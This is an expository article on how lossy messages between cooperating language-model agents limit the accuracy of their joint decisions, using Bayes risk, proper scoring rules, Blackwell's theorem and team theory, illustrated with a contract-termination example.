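# How lossy communication between cooperating AI agents limits the accuracy of their joint decisions

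## Beliefs, evidence and messages: the model of a team of agents

In software built on language models, a multi-agent system is a group of agents working on one task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, its own text to work from (its context) and sometimes a few tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The agents cooperate by sending one another messages, mostly in ordinary prose. Splitting the work this way means that no single context has to hold everything and each agent can specialise. But the agent that makes the final decision often works from a message and never sees the evidence behind it, so omissions and errors in the message carry over into the decision. There is a body of theory, much of it from 2026, on how much accuracy is lost this way. It builds on ideas that statisticians, economists and engineers developed in the mid-twentieth century.

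Suppose a company wants to know whether its contract with a supplier lets it leave early. One agent reads the contract, the amendments and two years of correspondence, and writes notes. A second agent condenses the notes into a paragraph. A third reads the paragraph and decides whether to send notice of termination. If a late amendment withdrew the exit clause and the second agent left that out, the third agent cannot recover it, however carefully it reads. It can notice that the paragraph is vague, and it can lower its confidence because summaries tend to omit things, but it cannot distinguish between two contract files that would have produced the same paragraph. The paragraph helps it decide only to the extent that the paragraph is more likely under one answer than under the other.

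### Beliefs and the cost of mistakes

In a running example, the true answer, Y, is yes or no, and the two are equally likely before anyone reads anything. The evidence, B, is a single verdict in this example, and it is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. The agents then pass the verdict along. Each message from one agent to the next is a *hop*, and each hop flips the verdict 10% of the time, independently of everything else. The contract pipeline has two hops, from reader to summariser and from summariser to decider.

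A *posterior* is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner gives to the possible answers after seeing some evidence. If the evidence points to yes, Bayes' rule gives yes a posterior of 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. An agent one hop away holds a verdict that is correct if the evidence and the hop were both right or both wrong, so its posterior for that verdict is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the decider, two hops away, the posterior is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. These figures assume a reasoner that knows every error rate and makes no mistakes. An actual language model may well report 95% based on a confidently worded paragraph, which would be a poor estimate of the posterior.

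A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an action is, given the truth. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *Bayes risk*, usually written V(B; ℓ), is the lowest average loss ℓ that any decision rule can reach with information B. In the running example, the Bayes risk under the 0–1 loss is 0.5 without evidence and 0.1 with it.

Whether evidence reduces the Bayes risk depends on the loss. Suppose that sending notice without the right to do so costs 20 (a lawsuit), while staying put when the company could have left costs 1 (another year of fees). An agent should then send notice only if its posterior for yes exceeds 20/21, or about 95%, but the evidence never raises it above 90%. So the best rule is to stay put whatever the evidence, and the Bayes risk is 0.5 with or without it, even though the same evidence cuts the error rate from 50% to 10%.

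Sometimes the last agent does not act at all and only reports probabilities, on which somebody else will act. Then the loss has to apply to the report. A *scoring rule* does this, and it is a *proper* scoring rule if reporting one's true posterior gives the best expected score. Two proper rules turn up constantly in this literature:

- *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the true answer. With logarithms to base 2, which put the result in bits, a report of 90% costs 0.15 if it was on the right answer and 3.32 if it was on the wrong one.
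- The *Brier score* codes the true answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, and adds up the squared differences from the reported probabilities. A report of 90% costs 0.02 or 1.62.

A scoring rule can look sensible and still not be proper. One example is a rule that sets an agent's loss to one minus the probability it gave to the truth. The table shows the expected losses of an agent whose posterior is 90% and that either reports that figure or exaggerates.

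| Scoring rule | Reports 90% | Reports 99% | Reports 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.469 | 0.677 | infinite |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| One minus the probability of the truth (not proper) | 0.180 | 0.108 | 0.100 |

The agent does best by feigning certainty under the last rule, but by reporting its actual beliefs under the two proper rules. Under the proper rules, the Bayes risk therefore depends only on the posteriors that the information supports. The theory relies on these rules because they let us measure the value of a message by its effect on the posterior.

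### Information and its loss

*Entropy*, written H(Y), measures uncertainty as the average negative log probability of the answer. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and 0.469 bits if their probabilities are 90% and 10%. The honest agent's expected log loss in the table is also 0.469 because entropy is the Bayes risk under log loss.

*Mutual information*, I(Y; B), is the average drop in uncertainty about Y from learning B. In the running example it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The conditional version, I(Y; B | M), measures how much the evidence B would still reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already has the message M. It is zero if M is a faithful copy of the verdict and the full 0.531 bits if M is blank.

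The last piece is the *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. Y → B → M means that the message M depends on the truth Y only through the evidence B. Someone who has thoroughly read the contract learns nothing more about the exit right from a summary of it. Such a message is called a *garbling* of the evidence because it can lose information but cannot add any.

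Whether a real summariser produces a garbling depends partly on how we classify what it already knows. A language model might know from training that courts tend to strike down amendments like the one in the file, so its summary could contain something that the file did not. The chain stays intact if we count whatever all the agents know from training as part of B, and treat knowledge that only one of them has as a separate piece of evidence entering at that agent. Calculation adds no information in the formal sense, even if an agent spends an hour working out what a tangled clause implies, because an ideal reasoner would have worked it out unaided. A real decider may still find the result very useful, and this gap between the ideal reader and the real one causes a good deal of trouble for the theory.

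### The network model

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) combined these pieces into a general model of an agent system in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. In the March 2026 version, the model is a finite directed acyclic graph, which is a finite set of nodes joined by arrows, where no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Each node is an agent, and each arrow carries a message. The model also covers back-and-forth conversations if each turn is counted as a separate node.

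Information about Y enters the network through a common signal B, the shared material from which the team works, and sometimes through private signals, one Z for each node that has its own source. Ao and colleagues call all of these *exogenous signals* because they come from outside the team. Everything that the agents write to one another is endogenous. A node takes what it receives, may add a random draw, and turns the result into a message for the next node. The random draw is included because language models choose their words partly by chance. Once the exogenous signals are fixed, this draw must be independent of Y. The last node receives a terminal message M and takes an action A, and the team incurs the loss ℓ(A, Y).

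ChatDev is a real system that fits the model fairly well. It imitates a small software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. *Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) studies ChatDev because its phases run in a clear sequence from design through coding to testing. The parts of the model correspond roughly to ChatDev and the contract pipeline as follows.

| Part of the model | Contract pipeline | ChatDev |
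|---|---|---|
| Target Y | Whether the company may leave | What the program has to do |
| Nodes | Reader, summariser, decider | Programmer, code reviewer, tester |
| Common signal B | The contract file | The user's request |
| Private signal Z | None (a phone call to the supplier would be one) | What happens when the tester runs the program |
| Messages | The notes, the paragraph | Design choices, code, review comments |
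| Terminal message M | The paragraph | The code and comments that reach the last role |
| Action A | Send notice or stay put | The finished program |

Many coding tools use a smaller network. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a main agent that may inspect a code repository, earlier failures and tool output, and an executor that has to edit one file or choose one tool under tighter limits. This is a network of two nodes and one hop, although the executor in that paper also has its own limited view of the task.

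When no private signals enter, the network is in the case of *common evidence*. Everything the agents write then depends only on B and on chance, so no agent adds new information about the answer. Not every agent has to read B, and in the contract pipeline only the first one does. The running example is a case of common evidence. ChatDev is one only until somebody runs the program, because the run can provide new information about the answer.

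The model also limits the terminal message. Ao and colleagues measure this limit by the logarithm of the number of different messages that the last node could receive. A bare yes or no has a budget of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 stock phrases has 10. Designers accept a limit, and send summaries instead of whole files, partly to save money. Providers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and they charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Salim and Khatoonabadi ran ChatDev on 30 programming tasks with GPT-5 in every role. On average, 53.9% of the tokens in a task were input, 24.4% were output and 21.6% were used for reasoning. The code review phase, in which programmer and reviewer hand the full code back and forth, averaged 59.4% of all tokens, against 8.6% for writing the code. These figures come from one system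 and one model.

In this model, job titles and rounds of discussion matter only through their effect on the information that reaches the last node. It follows that no such network can beat a single ideal decision maker who sees all the exogenous signals. This benchmark is demanding because, as Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, the ideal decision maker has no capacity limit and reads a thousand pages as well as one. The basic model also assumes that the deciding agent cannot go back to the source behind its message, whereas many real agents can. In a November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues study a coordinator that can revisit the source records before it settles on a plan.

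### The economic theory of teams

The nodes in the graph need not be language models. Economists studied the same structure in the 1950s with offices and firms in mind. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) presented the team as a deliberately simple first step towards a scientific account of organisations. The theory drew on statistical decision theory, game theory, and the work of Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon on communication, which also contributed the concepts of entropy and mutual information. It made explicit the cost of gathering information and getting it to the person who decides, which economic models of the time had mostly left out.

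Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. Team theory is used to determine who should decide what and who should know what, and to find the best decision rules given that division. Radner places it midway between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory. The common interest keeps the theory simple because no member gains by distorting a report, so every loss comes from what the members do not know or cannot convey. The model fits AI agents that one operator assigns to a single goal, at least as long as they pursue that goal.

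Even so, teams can be hard to optimise. Radner and Marschak (1955) circulated the early mathematics in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, which was published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. A later paper, *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, credits Radner with solving an easier special case. If all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the loss is quadratic, there is an optimal solution in which each member's action is a linear function of what that member has observed. The same paper cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Marschak and Radner's 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, covers the subject at length and focuses on the best ways to provide information and distribute it among a team's members.

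Ao and colleagues acknowledge the connection to team theory. Their team problem reduces to the much easier one of choosing what the last agent sees, but only when the agents have common evidence. When agents hold different private evidence, the difficulties of classical team theory return. Ao and colleagues cite a 1968 counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen, in which the best rules may require one member to signal to another through its actions. Classical team theory also assumes that each member follows the rule the designer picks, whereas the designer of an agent system writes a prompt, and the rule the agent follows depends on how the model's training leads it to respond.

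### The several meanings of "tax"

Papers on agent systems use the word "tax" for several different drawbacks of working together. One is lost information, for which the exact term is *communication loss*, the rise in Bayes risk when a decision rests on the message instead of the full evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, build on Marschak but measure something broader, the score of one model that holds a whole problem minus the score of two copies that hold different parts of it and talk. Facts that an agent makes up count towards that gap as much as facts that it fails to pass on. For Xie and colleagues, the "protocol tax" is the amount by which a message widens the gap between how well the receiving agent does and how well the best agent of the same limited kind could do, and it can be negative. Anchan and Sen use "handoff tax" for the failures that follow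 when an agent starts from a summary by another agent of the same model, and contrast it with an "attention tax" on long contexts, whereas *The Handoff Tax* (2026) is about one model taking over another model's unfinished run. In *The Interaction Tax*, the tax is a loss of variety, because agents that read each other's work quickly come to agree. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTaxo*, use "communication tax" for tokens spent on duplicated text, for instance when one agent's reasoning goes to another for checking. Salim and Khatoonabadi regard the large share of input tokens in ChatDev as strong evidence of this tax, though their count does not separate first readings from repeated ones. Token use and communication loss can easily move in opposite directions. Forwarding the entire contract at every hop would use a great many tokens and lose no information, while a one-word verdict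 uses very few and can lose the amendment.

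## Why relaying shared evidence cannot beat one ideal decision maker

If agents only pass shared evidence along, their team cannot do better on average than one ideal decision maker who sees that evidence directly. The proof takes a few lines and rests on a theorem about statistical experiments from the early 1950s. The same theorem gives the conditions under which one message is at least as good as another for every purpose, and often neither of two messages meets them.

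### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

When evidence has finitely many outcomes, garbling it amounts to multiplying two tables. Table P gives the probability of each outcome (columns) given each possible answer (rows). Table G gives the probability of each message (columns) given each outcome (rows). Their product, Q = PG, gives the probability of each message given each answer. In the running example, the evidence is right 90% of the time and a hop flips it 10% of the time, so P and G both have the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Q then has the rows (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82), so the verdict from one hop away is right 82% of the time. G is the same whether or not the company may leave, so the message depends on the true answer only through the evidence.

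The definition depends only on probabilities, not on where a message came from. Suppose a second lawyer reads the file independently and gives a verdict that is right 82% of the time. This verdict also counts as a garbling of the 90% verdict, although neither was derived from the other. Their origin makes no difference to a single decision maker who will see only one of the two.

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling to decisions. Call P *more informative* than Q if it allows a Bayes risk at least as low for every loss and every set of starting probabilities. The theorem is that the two comparisons always agree:

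Q = PG for some G, if and only if V(P; ℓ) ≤ V(Q; ℓ) for every loss ℓ and every prior.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the step from left to right with a simulation. Someone who holds P can run its outcome through G and apply the best rule for Q to the result. This performs as well as having Q, and a better rule for P may exist.

It is harder to prove that if P is more informative than Q, then Q is a garbling of P. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves this with a game between two players. One player picks a garbling of P. The other picks losses and a decision rule, and tries to make the rule do worse with the garbled P than with Q. If P is more informative than Q, then for each choice the opponent could make, some garbling does at least as well as Q. An equilibrium theorem then guarantees that a single garbling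 does so against every choice. Suppose some message were more likely under this garbling than under Q, given some answer. The opponent could attach a loss to exactly that combination, and the rule would do worse with the garbled P. So no entry of the garbled table exceeds the matching entry of Q, and since the rows of both tables add up to 1, the tables are equal.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) took the decision-based comparison from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman and proved the hard direction only for questions with two possible answers. Sherman and Stein then extended the result to all experiments with finitely many outcomes. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

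One of several equivalent conditions Börgers lists is that each posterior after the garbled message is an average of the posteriors that the original evidence would have produced. For example, a decider one hop away that reads "yes" has a posterior of 82%. Had it seen the original verdict, its posterior would have been 90% with probability 0.9 and 10% with probability 0.1, and 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. Garbling therefore moves posteriors closer together without changing their overall average.

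Information theory has a counterpart, the *data-processing inequality*. If Y → B → M is a Markov chain, then I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; B), so a garbling never carries more bits about the answer than its source. In the running example, one hop cuts the mutual information from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. However, a message that carries fewer bits than another is not necessarily a garbling of it.

### The dominance result and its premises

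Ao and colleagues apply this reasoning to agent networks in their Proposition 6. Write S for all the exogenous signals together. The proposition is that

expected loss of the team ≥ V(S; ℓ)

for every bounded loss ℓ and every finite network without cycles.

The proof gives a central decision maker S, every agent's instructions and a supply of random draws. It can simulate the team by writing the first agent's message, feeding that to the second agent's procedure, and continuing until it reaches the final action. Its actions then have the same statistical relation to the truth as the team's, so its expected loss is the same. For any given value of S, the team's expected loss is an average over the actions it might take, and at least one of those actions does no worse than the average. The central decision maker can therefore match or beat the team by taking the best action for the S it sees.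 In the running example, if it imitated two noisy hops with random draws, it would err 24.4% of the time, like the decider at the end of the chain. If it acted directly on the verdict it had seen, it would err 10% of the time.

The argument requires the centre to see all the exogenous signals, because the simulation breaks down at the first agent that uses something the centre lacks. If a tester runs the program and the centre has read only the user's request, the proposition does not determine which of them will do better. The model also assumes that signals depend only on the task, whereas real agents often use earlier messages to decide which test to run or which document to open. The inequality still holds if the results of all the tests they might have run are counted as signals, but the centre then sees results that the team never obtained, so the bound is looser.

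The agents' internal randomness must be unrelated to the truth once S is fixed. This condition fails if an agent kept notes from an earlier run in which somebody had checked the answer, because its output would vary with the truth even with S fixed. Such notes must be counted among the exogenous signals, as must private knowledge from training. For a team of different models, the centre must therefore have everything each model learned in training, and perhaps no existing model comes close to that.

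Banning cycles lets the centre process the agents in an order that makes every message available before an agent needs it. The ban still allows agents to converse in turns.

The ideal decision maker is the most demanding premise, and it assumes more than unlimited capacity. To simulate the agents, a centre only needs to be able to run each agent's procedure. But V(S; ℓ) is the loss of a decision maker who finds the best action for every combination of signals. As *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) points out, this requires knowing, or at least estimating, both the prior and the process that generates the signals. In the contract example, the centre would need to know how often amendments of this kind withdraw an exit clause and how often a contract file is incomplete.

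### One encoder in place of a network

With common evidence and a limit on the size of the terminal message, Ao and colleagues can say more. An *encoder* is a rule that turns the evidence B into a message, possibly with some randomness. Their Theorem 7 is an equality:

lowest expected loss of any network with at most K terminal messages = lowest V(M; ℓ) of any encoder with at most K messages.

Any network of agents that share the same evidence B is equivalent to some encoder followed by a final agent. Everything the agents write depends only on B and on chance, so the agents before the last one together define a table of probabilities for the message M given B, which is an encoder. Conversely, two agents can reproduce any encoder if one applies it and the other acts on the result. When the evidence is shared and the communication limit is fixed, choosing an arrangement of planners, critics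 and rounds of review is therefore equivalent to choosing one such table.

Ao and colleagues conclude from this that if a structured record is more informative than free text in Blackwell's sense, a design that passes on the record can always do at least as well as one that passes on the text. This strict condition holds only if one can produce something equivalent to the text from the record alone, so a form with no field for unusual amendments fails it when the text mentions one.

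The limit K is less restrictive than it looks. An encoder that knows the loss can work out the best action and send only its name, so a choice between two actions never needs more than two distinct messages. *On the degradations of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2026) shows a related result for yes-or-no questions with symmetric evidence, where the best two-valued message has exactly the same average error rate as the evidence itself. A 100-token paragraph of ordinary prose, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, can carry up to about 1,660 bits, far more than most decisions require. The usual difficulty is that the writer does not know exactly what the decision will be or what is at stake.

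Suppose half the contract files are clear and half are murky. The verdict is right 99% of the time on clear files and 61% of the time on murky ones. The reader knows which kind of file it has but may send only one bit. The table compares two ways to use that bit, first for a plain guess and then for the earlier decision, in which a wrongful notice carries a loss of 20 and a missed exit a loss of 1.

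| What the decider receives | Bits about the answer | Error rate of a plain guess | Average loss with stakes of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict and its strength | 0.477 | 20% | 0.30 |
| The verdict only | 0.278 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Whether or not there is a strong yes | 0.289 | 25.5% | 0.30 |

The bare verdict keeps all the information needed for a plain guess, but it is worthless at stakes of 20 to 1, because its 80% posterior falls short of the 95% needed to justify sending notice. The message about a strong yes keeps all the information needed to decide whether to send notice, but it raises the error rate of a plain guess. Neither message is a garbling of the other, so choosing between them requires knowing which decision the message is for.

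*Rate-distortion theory*, Claude Shannon's account of lossy compression, deals with this kind of problem. Given a source and a measure of distortion, it defines the lowest rate, in bits, at which an encoder can keep the average distortion at or below a level D. This rate is found by minimising I(B; M) over all encoders that meet that condition. The classical measures of distortion compare the reconstruction with the original, for example by counting wrong pixels in a picture. For a team of agents, the natural measure is the loss in the final decision, so a summary may omit nine tenths of the contract without any distortion by that measure. Shannon's limit is also an average rate that encoders can reach by compressing many cases together, whereas the limit K applies to each decision separately.

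The *information bottleneck* judges a message by a general measure of relevance instead of by the decision it leads to. The method seeks a message that has little mutual information with the evidence but much with the answer, typically by minimising I(B; M) − β I(M; Y), where β sets the weight on information about the answer. Ao and colleagues note that their design problem takes this form if relevance is measured by I(M; Y). That measure is right for an agent that reports probabilities under log loss, but for other losses it can favour the worse message. In the table, the message about a strong yes carries slightly more information about the answer than the bare verdict but leads to more wrong guesses. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, adds that both frameworks start from categories and goals fixed by the designer, although a sender and a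 receiver with different capacities may not be able to distinguish the same situations.

### When the message with fewer bits is better

Suppose the reader knows for certain whether the company may leave, and the company can choose between two summarisers. The candid one gives the correct answer half the time and otherwise writes that it could not tell. The confident one always gives an answer and is wrong 20% of the time. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the candid message carries 0.5 bits and the confident one only 0.278. But a decider who has to pick an answer is right more often with the confident summariser (80% of the time) than with the candid one (75%), whose reader must guess at random in half the cases.

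At stakes of 20 to 1, the ranking of the two summarisers reverses. The confident summariser's message never justifies sending notice, so the average loss stays at 0.5. The candid summariser's message justifies sending notice whenever it reports a yes, which lowers the average loss to 0.25. Because each summariser leads to a lower loss at some stakes, Blackwell's theorem implies that neither message is a garbling of the other.

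Much depends on how often the candid summariser gives up. If it gave up in only 40% of cases and tossed a coin for the missing answers, it would be right 60% + 20% = 80% of the time, with the same error rate whichever answer was true. The confident message would then be a garbling of the candid one and could never be better. This happens exactly when the candid summariser gives up at most twice as often as the confident one is wrong, an old result that *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information for Linear Codes* (2024) restates in terms of channel capacity.

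When more than 40% of the candid summariser's answers are missing, the confident message is better for some decisions, even though the candid one still carries more mutual information until well past that point. Kougang-Yombi and Hązła (2024), in *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison*, work out when a message that is sometimes missing carries at least as much mutual information as one that is sometimes wrong, whatever the starting probabilities. For an error rate of 20%, this holds until about 72% of the answers are missing. With 50% missing, the candid summariser therefore carries more mutual information from any uncertain starting point, but it is still the worse source for a plain guess.

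A signal can also carry more bits about the state yet lead to worse decisions, because some of those bits concern distinctions that don't affect the decision. Rauh and colleagues construct a case with three possible states and two signals. One action gives a reward of 1 in the second state, the other gives 1 in the third, and neither gives any reward in the first. Signal 1 leaves an average of 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the state and Signal 2 leaves only 0.91, but the best decision rule has an average reward of 1/2 with Signal 1 and 3/8 with Signal 2. Signal 2 is good at identifying the first state, where the choice of action doesn't matter, but poor at identifying the second. Similarly, a summariser can preserve the names and dates in a contract but lose the details that matter to the decision.

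The order of the steps matters too. Garbling a finished message never helps, but Rauh and colleagues show that a change made before a noisy step can. Suppose two readers have the same file and write for the same summariser, which drops 10% of the remarks it receives and never invents one. The first reader writes a remark only if an amendment has withdrawn the exit clause. If no remark arrives, the decider can be only 1/1.1, or 91%, sure that the clause still stands. That is not enough to send notice at stakes of 20 to 1, so the average loss stays at 0.5. The second reader writes a remark only if the clause still stands. Any remark that arrives now proves that the company can leave, so it leaves in 90% of the cases where it can, and the average loss falls to 0.05. Rauh and colleagues also give an example in which even merging some states of the world before a noisy channel improves the result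 for one particular decision.

Noise can also be harmless. In the original running example, the 90% verdict was already useless at stakes of 20 to 1, so garbling it further would not make the decision worse.

### Several receivers and conflicting interests

Everything so far concerns one final decider. When several agents act, their signals not only inform them but also correlate their actions (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010, *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*). For example, a team might succeed only if both of its members choose correctly. If each member receives an independent verdict that is right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time. If both receive the same verdict and it is right only 85% of the time, the team succeeds 85% of the time. The team does better with the shared verdict even though each member's signal is now a garbling of the one it had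 before.

The dominance result still holds in this example, since a centre that saw both independent verdicts and chose both actions would succeed 90% of the time, compared with the team's 81%. But the agents' messages cannot be judged separately. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) makes the same point about opponents. One player's signal can look like a garbling of another signal when considered alone, but not be one when all the players' signals are considered together, because the link between them has changed. Lehrer and colleagues extended Blackwell's theorem to teams of two with finitely many signals. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) extended it to teams of any size, using correlated garbling, in which the noise in different members' signals may be linked.

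Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows a limit of the reduction to one encoder. One agent observes a random number exactly and may shift it, for a penalty. Another sees the shifted number through noise and has to estimate it. Linear rules are not the best here, even though all the random quantities follow bell curves and the penalties are quadratic. The first agent can do better by shifting the number to one of a few widely spaced values, which its partner can tell apart despite the noise, so the shift also serves as a message. A single agent who saw the original number and made both choices would still do better than the pair, since it could leave the number alone and report it with no penalty. But because the two agents hold different evidence, the better rule cannot be described as an encoder of shared evidence.

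Conflicting interests are a more serious limit, because losing information can then improve the decision. Suppose the reader belongs to a consultancy that earns nothing if the company stays. If the company is allowed to leave, the consultancy prefers notice, then negotiation, then staying. If the company is not allowed to leave, the consultancy prefers negotiation, then notice, then staying. The company loses nothing if it correctly sends notice or stays, 4 if it does either wrongly, and 1 if it negotiates. With a perfect channel, the company cannot learn anything. If any report persuaded it to stay, the consultancy would never send that report, so the company always negotiates and loses 1.

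If the channel loses half of all messages and the consultancy writes only when the company has the right to leave, a message that arrives is conclusive, and the company sends notice. Silence leaves a one-in-three chance that the company has that right, so negotiating is still best, with an expected loss of 1 against 4/3 for staying. The consultancy has no reason to lie, because when the company has no right to leave, silence leads to the negotiation the consultancy wants. The company's average loss falls to 0.75. In *Noisy Talk*, a 2007 paper, Blume, Board and Kawamura proved more generally that, in a standard model of advice from a biased expert, a small amount of noise can raise welfare for almost every degree of bias. The effect depends entirely on the consultancy's incentives. If it shared the company's losses, the perfect channel would reduce them to zero.

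"Better information" has to be defined differently in games. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) compares sources that make public announcements, and ranks one source above another if the first can match the second's set of equilibrium outcomes in every game.

### The bound and actual systems

Proposition 6 sets a lower bound on the team's loss. The same bound applies to any single language model that sees the same signals, because a real model is not an ideal decision maker either. If the bound is a 10% error rate, the proposition is consistent with a single model that errs 25% of the time and a team that errs 18% of the time, or the reverse. It therefore gives no reason to expect that merging a particular team into one prompt will help.

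Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, prove a similar bound and report teams that beat their best member. In their setting, each agent has private information, which they take to include its training data. They show that any vote, weighted average or debate yields a garbling of the agents' pooled private information. In each round of a debate, an opinion depends only on the speaker's own information and on earlier opinions, so the final consensus depends only on the pooled information. Their proof treats an opinion as a fixed function of what the agent knows, whereas language models pick their answers partly at random. Ao and colleagues' version allows for this randomness, so the conclusion still holds.

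No one can pool all the models' information, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the result. They estimate the probability each model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question, multiply these probabilities across models, and choose the option with the highest product. This method is exact if the models initially consider every option equally likely and their private information is independent given the correct answer. If two models learned the same thing from the same source, multiplying their probabilities counts it twice.

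They tested the method with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six sets of questions. On 126 questions in formal logic, the best single model scored 58.7%, a majority vote 61.9%, the various forms of debate between 56% and 71%, and the product rule 73.7%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the vote scored 80.3%, the best single model 82.7%, and the product rule 84.3%. HellaSwag had 300 questions, so a gap of a point or two could be due to chance, but the product rule's 15-point gain over the best single model in formal logic is large. This gain does not contradict either theorem, because the five models hold different information and none of them is an ideal decision maker with access to all of it.

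Ao and colleagues conclude from their result that a comparison isolates the effect of an architecture only if all the systems receive the same exogenous signals and the same room for the terminal message. Otherwise a gain may come from extra information. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with voting and debate does not quite meet this condition, because their method includes a small network, trained on a few hundred questions with known answers, that turns similarity scores into probabilities. The voting and debating teams did not use those questions. When Zhang and colleagues removed this calibration step, multiplying the raw scores brought only marginal gains.

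## What a distorted belief costs the decision

The dominance result sets a limit that no team can beat, but it does not show how far short of that limit a particular message leaves the last agent. Theorem 8 in the March 2026 version of Ao and colleagues' paper gives the exact shortfall for an agent that reports probabilities. This communication loss equals the *posterior distortion*, the expected divergence between the posterior given the full evidence and the posterior given the message.

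### The theorem and its proof

Write H for the full evidence and M for a message that somebody produces from H, perhaps with random draws that have no other connection to the truth. The two posteriors are π_H and π_M. Let s(q, y) be the loss that a proper scoring rule assigns to the report q when the true answer is y. The divergence that belongs to this rule is

D(p, q) = Σ p(y) [s(q, y) − s(p, y)], summed over the answers y.

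This is the extra loss that an agent with posterior p should expect if it reports q instead. It is never negative, because under a proper rule no report beats the true posterior. The theorem is that

V(M; s) − V(H; s) = E[D(π_H, π_M)],

provided that both expected scores are finite. The proof has four steps.

1. Under a proper rule, the best report is the posterior. So V(H; s) is the average of s(π_H, Y), and V(M; s) is the average of s(π_M, Y).
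2. Take all the cases with one particular contract file and one particular message. The message came from the file and from chance, so someone who has the file learns nothing about the answer from the message. In these cases the answer is y with probability π_H(y), whatever the message was.
3. The expected extra loss from reporting π_M in these cases is therefore Σ π_H(y) [s(π_M, y) − s(π_H, y)], which is D(π_H, π_M).
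4. Averaging over all files and messages gives the theorem.

The second step assumes that the message is a garbling of the file, meaning it adds no information about the answer beyond what the file contains. If the summariser had phoned the supplier before writing, the message would add such information, and the last agent might do better with the message than with the file.

A scoring rule is *strictly* proper if the true posterior is the only best report, a property that Gneiting and Raftery (2004) study in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Log loss and the Brier score both have it. Under such a rule, the communication loss is zero only if the message leads to the same posterior as the full evidence. Such a message is called *sufficient*. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, prove that a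 message has zero communication loss under every possible loss function if and only if it is sufficient. A sufficient message can be very short. If the reader of the contract works out its posterior correctly and writes only "yes, 99%", the message keeps all the information that bears on whether the company may leave.

Bröcker (2008) derived a form of the identity for weather forecasts in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg (1982) with a similar decomposition for yes-or-no events. In machine learning, the same quantity is called *grouping loss*, because it arises when a classifier gives one score to a group of cases whose true probabilities differ.

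### Log loss and the Brier score

Under log loss, s(q, y) is −log q(y), so the divergence becomes Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Its average compares the probability of the answer given both file and message with its probability given the message alone. This average is by definition the conditional mutual information I(Y; H | M), which is therefore the communication loss under log loss.

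Under the Brier score, an agent with posterior p that reports q expects a loss of 1 − 2 Σ p(y)q(y) + Σ q(y)². If it reports p, it expects 1 − Σ p(y)². The difference is Σ [p(y) − q(y)]², so the communication loss is the expected squared distance between the two posteriors.

In the running example, the verdict supported by the evidence has a posterior of 90%. After one hop, the decider assigns 82% to whichever verdict it receives. The table compares the posterior given the evidence with the decider's posterior, both for the original verdict.

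| What the hop did | Share of cases | Posterior of the original verdict | Brier divergence | Log-loss divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the verdict on | 90% | 82% instead of 90% | 0.0128 | 0.036 |
| Flipped it | 10% | 18% instead of 90% | 1.0368 | 1.786 |
| Average | | | 0.1152 | 0.211 |

The Bayes risks give the same result. One hop raises the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.2952 and the log loss from 0.469 to 0.680 bits. Flipped verdicts account for about 90% of the Brier distortion and 85% of the log-loss distortion. The rest arises because the decider cannot tell faithful verdicts from flipped ones, so it has to lower its confidence in both.

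### When accuracy hides the distortion

The theorem also covers the many agents that choose an answer without reporting a probability, because any loss can be turned into a proper scoring rule. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) does this by assigning each report the loss of the action that would be best if the report were true. *Significance-Driven Semantic Communication* (2026) uses the resulting divergence to measure the value of a message under an arbitrary loss.

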